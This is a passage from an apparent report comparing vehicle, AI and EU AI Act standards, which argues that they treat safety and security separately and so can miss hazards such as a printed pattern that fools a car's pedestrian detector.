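| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Malfunctions in vehicle electronics | Requires communication between safety and security staff |
| ISO 21448 | First edition, 2022 | Functional insufficiencies in vehicles | Leaves out deliberate attacks |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | First edition, 2021 | Vehicle cyber security | Requires communication with related disciplines and includes safety harm in its impact ratings |
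| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | Safety of AI in vehicles | Covers evidence for a safety argument; the scope does not mention attacks |
| PAS 11281 | Published 2018 | Effect of security on vehicle safety | Recommends a security-informed risk assessment |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Safety of autonomous products | Requires a safety case and a security plan, and leaves security methods to other documents |
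| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024 | AI and functional safety in any industry | Provides information, not requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development | Successor to TR 5469, in three parts | The guidance in Part 2 includes the effect of security threats on safety |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Final draft, June 2026 | Security threats to AI systems | Gives guidance on threats; the scope does not mention hazard analysis |
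| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published January 2026 | Basic cyber security for AI models and systems | Sets security requirements without a joint hazard analysis |
| prEN 18282 | European draft | Cyber security for AI systems | Covers the security side of the EU's AI Act |

ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 impose a useful but weak duty to communicate. A manufacturer could satisfy it with a monthly meeting and written minutes, even if nobody mentioned printed patterns. Johnson and Kelly (2019) observe in *Devil's in the Detail* that few standards discuss managing both kinds of risk, and that fewer still explain in detail how safety and security interact within a system.

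The boundaries between the vehicle standards also create a gap, because three teams could each follow their own standard and all miss the same cause. The printed T-shirt causes H1 without breaking any electronics, so the team working under ISO 26262 may leave it out. The team working under ISO 21448 can exclude it because the wearer acts on purpose. The security team might overlook it if its members think of attacks only as intrusions into the car's computers.

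PAS 11281, a British code of practice, comes closest to closing this gap. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, it recommends that engineers consider how security could change the system boundary, the list of other systems that can affect safety, the stakeholders and the validity of the safety assumptions. Those assumptions would include the one that a pedestrian in daylight is easy to detect. Bloomfield and colleagues expect industry to find the code challenging. Its provisions are also recommendations, so a company can claim to follow good automotive practice without using it.

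Newer documents deal with learned components directly but mostly keep the old division between safety and security. ISO's *Road vehicles* describes the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 as covering AI that performs badly or malfunctions in a road vehicle, the quality and completeness of data, and the evidence for a safety argument. Someone applying it to the car's detector could address missing images of wheelchair users under data completeness, but the scope doesn't mention an attacker who might have removed them. In February, ISO (2026) listed a proposal for a new Part 1 on definitions and concepts.

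ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), describes AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. The car's detector is an example of AI inside a safety function. A fixed speed limit that applied regardless of the network's output would be a conventional safety function.

Its successor series, TS 22440, may give safety engineers more help with attacks. Part 2 will include general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 1 will contain the requirements, but its scope does not mention security in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing from the German standards body. The series was still unfinished on 11 April 2026, when the comment period closed for a committee draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial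 intelligence*.

The committees writing the standards are divided along the same lines as the fields. Specialists in AI and functional safety are writing TS 22440, while a different group, on security controls, is responsible for ISO/IEC 27090, according to the listing for ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2026). The scope of an earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2025), covers the consequences of security threats to AI systems and ways to detect and reduce those threats. A security engineer could use it to find attacks on the car's network but would need another document to work out which attacks lead to H1.

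### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cyber security in a single article, but deals with accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of all three and to perform consistently throughout their life. The paragraph on accidents requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible measures. The paragraph on attacks requires resilience to unauthorised people who exploit weaknesses, for example by poisoning training data or designing inputs to make a model err.

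If Article 15 applied to the car, its paragraph on errors would cover fog and its paragraph on attacks would cover the printed T-shirt. The article's reference to designed inputs fits the T-shirt better than UNECE's definition of vehicle cyber security, which depends on a threat to an electronic component. But Article 15 doesn't require a joint analysis, so a company could report separately on accuracy in fog and resistance to patterns, and miss that training against patterns might have made the network worse in fog.

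The article's duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new start date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including safety components in road traffic management, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

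Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars. Instead, the European Commission has to take the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, into account when it writes new rules under the laws on vehicle approval. Until it does, the manufacturer of the emergency-braking system has no direct duty under Article 15, although UNECE's regulation still requires cyber security for approval. A learned system that controls traffic lights could therefore have to meet the article's requirements before cars do.

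The Act applies more directly to medical devices than to cars. Under the version the EU adopted in 2024, a medical device that is an AI system, or uses AI as a safety component, counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. Software that recommends insulin doses could meet this condition, and its maker would then have to address both faulty and falsified glucose readings. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices into the same group as cars, and the article would then affect them indirectly too.

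Companies will be able to use European standards to show that they comply, once the Commission has accepted them for that purpose. The article covers accuracy, robustness and cyber security together, but the draft standards cover them separately, with cyber security in prEN 18282 and accuracy and robustness in prEN 18229-2. A manufacturer who follows both will still have to check whether a defence against falsified glucose readings makes the software reject unusual but genuine ones.
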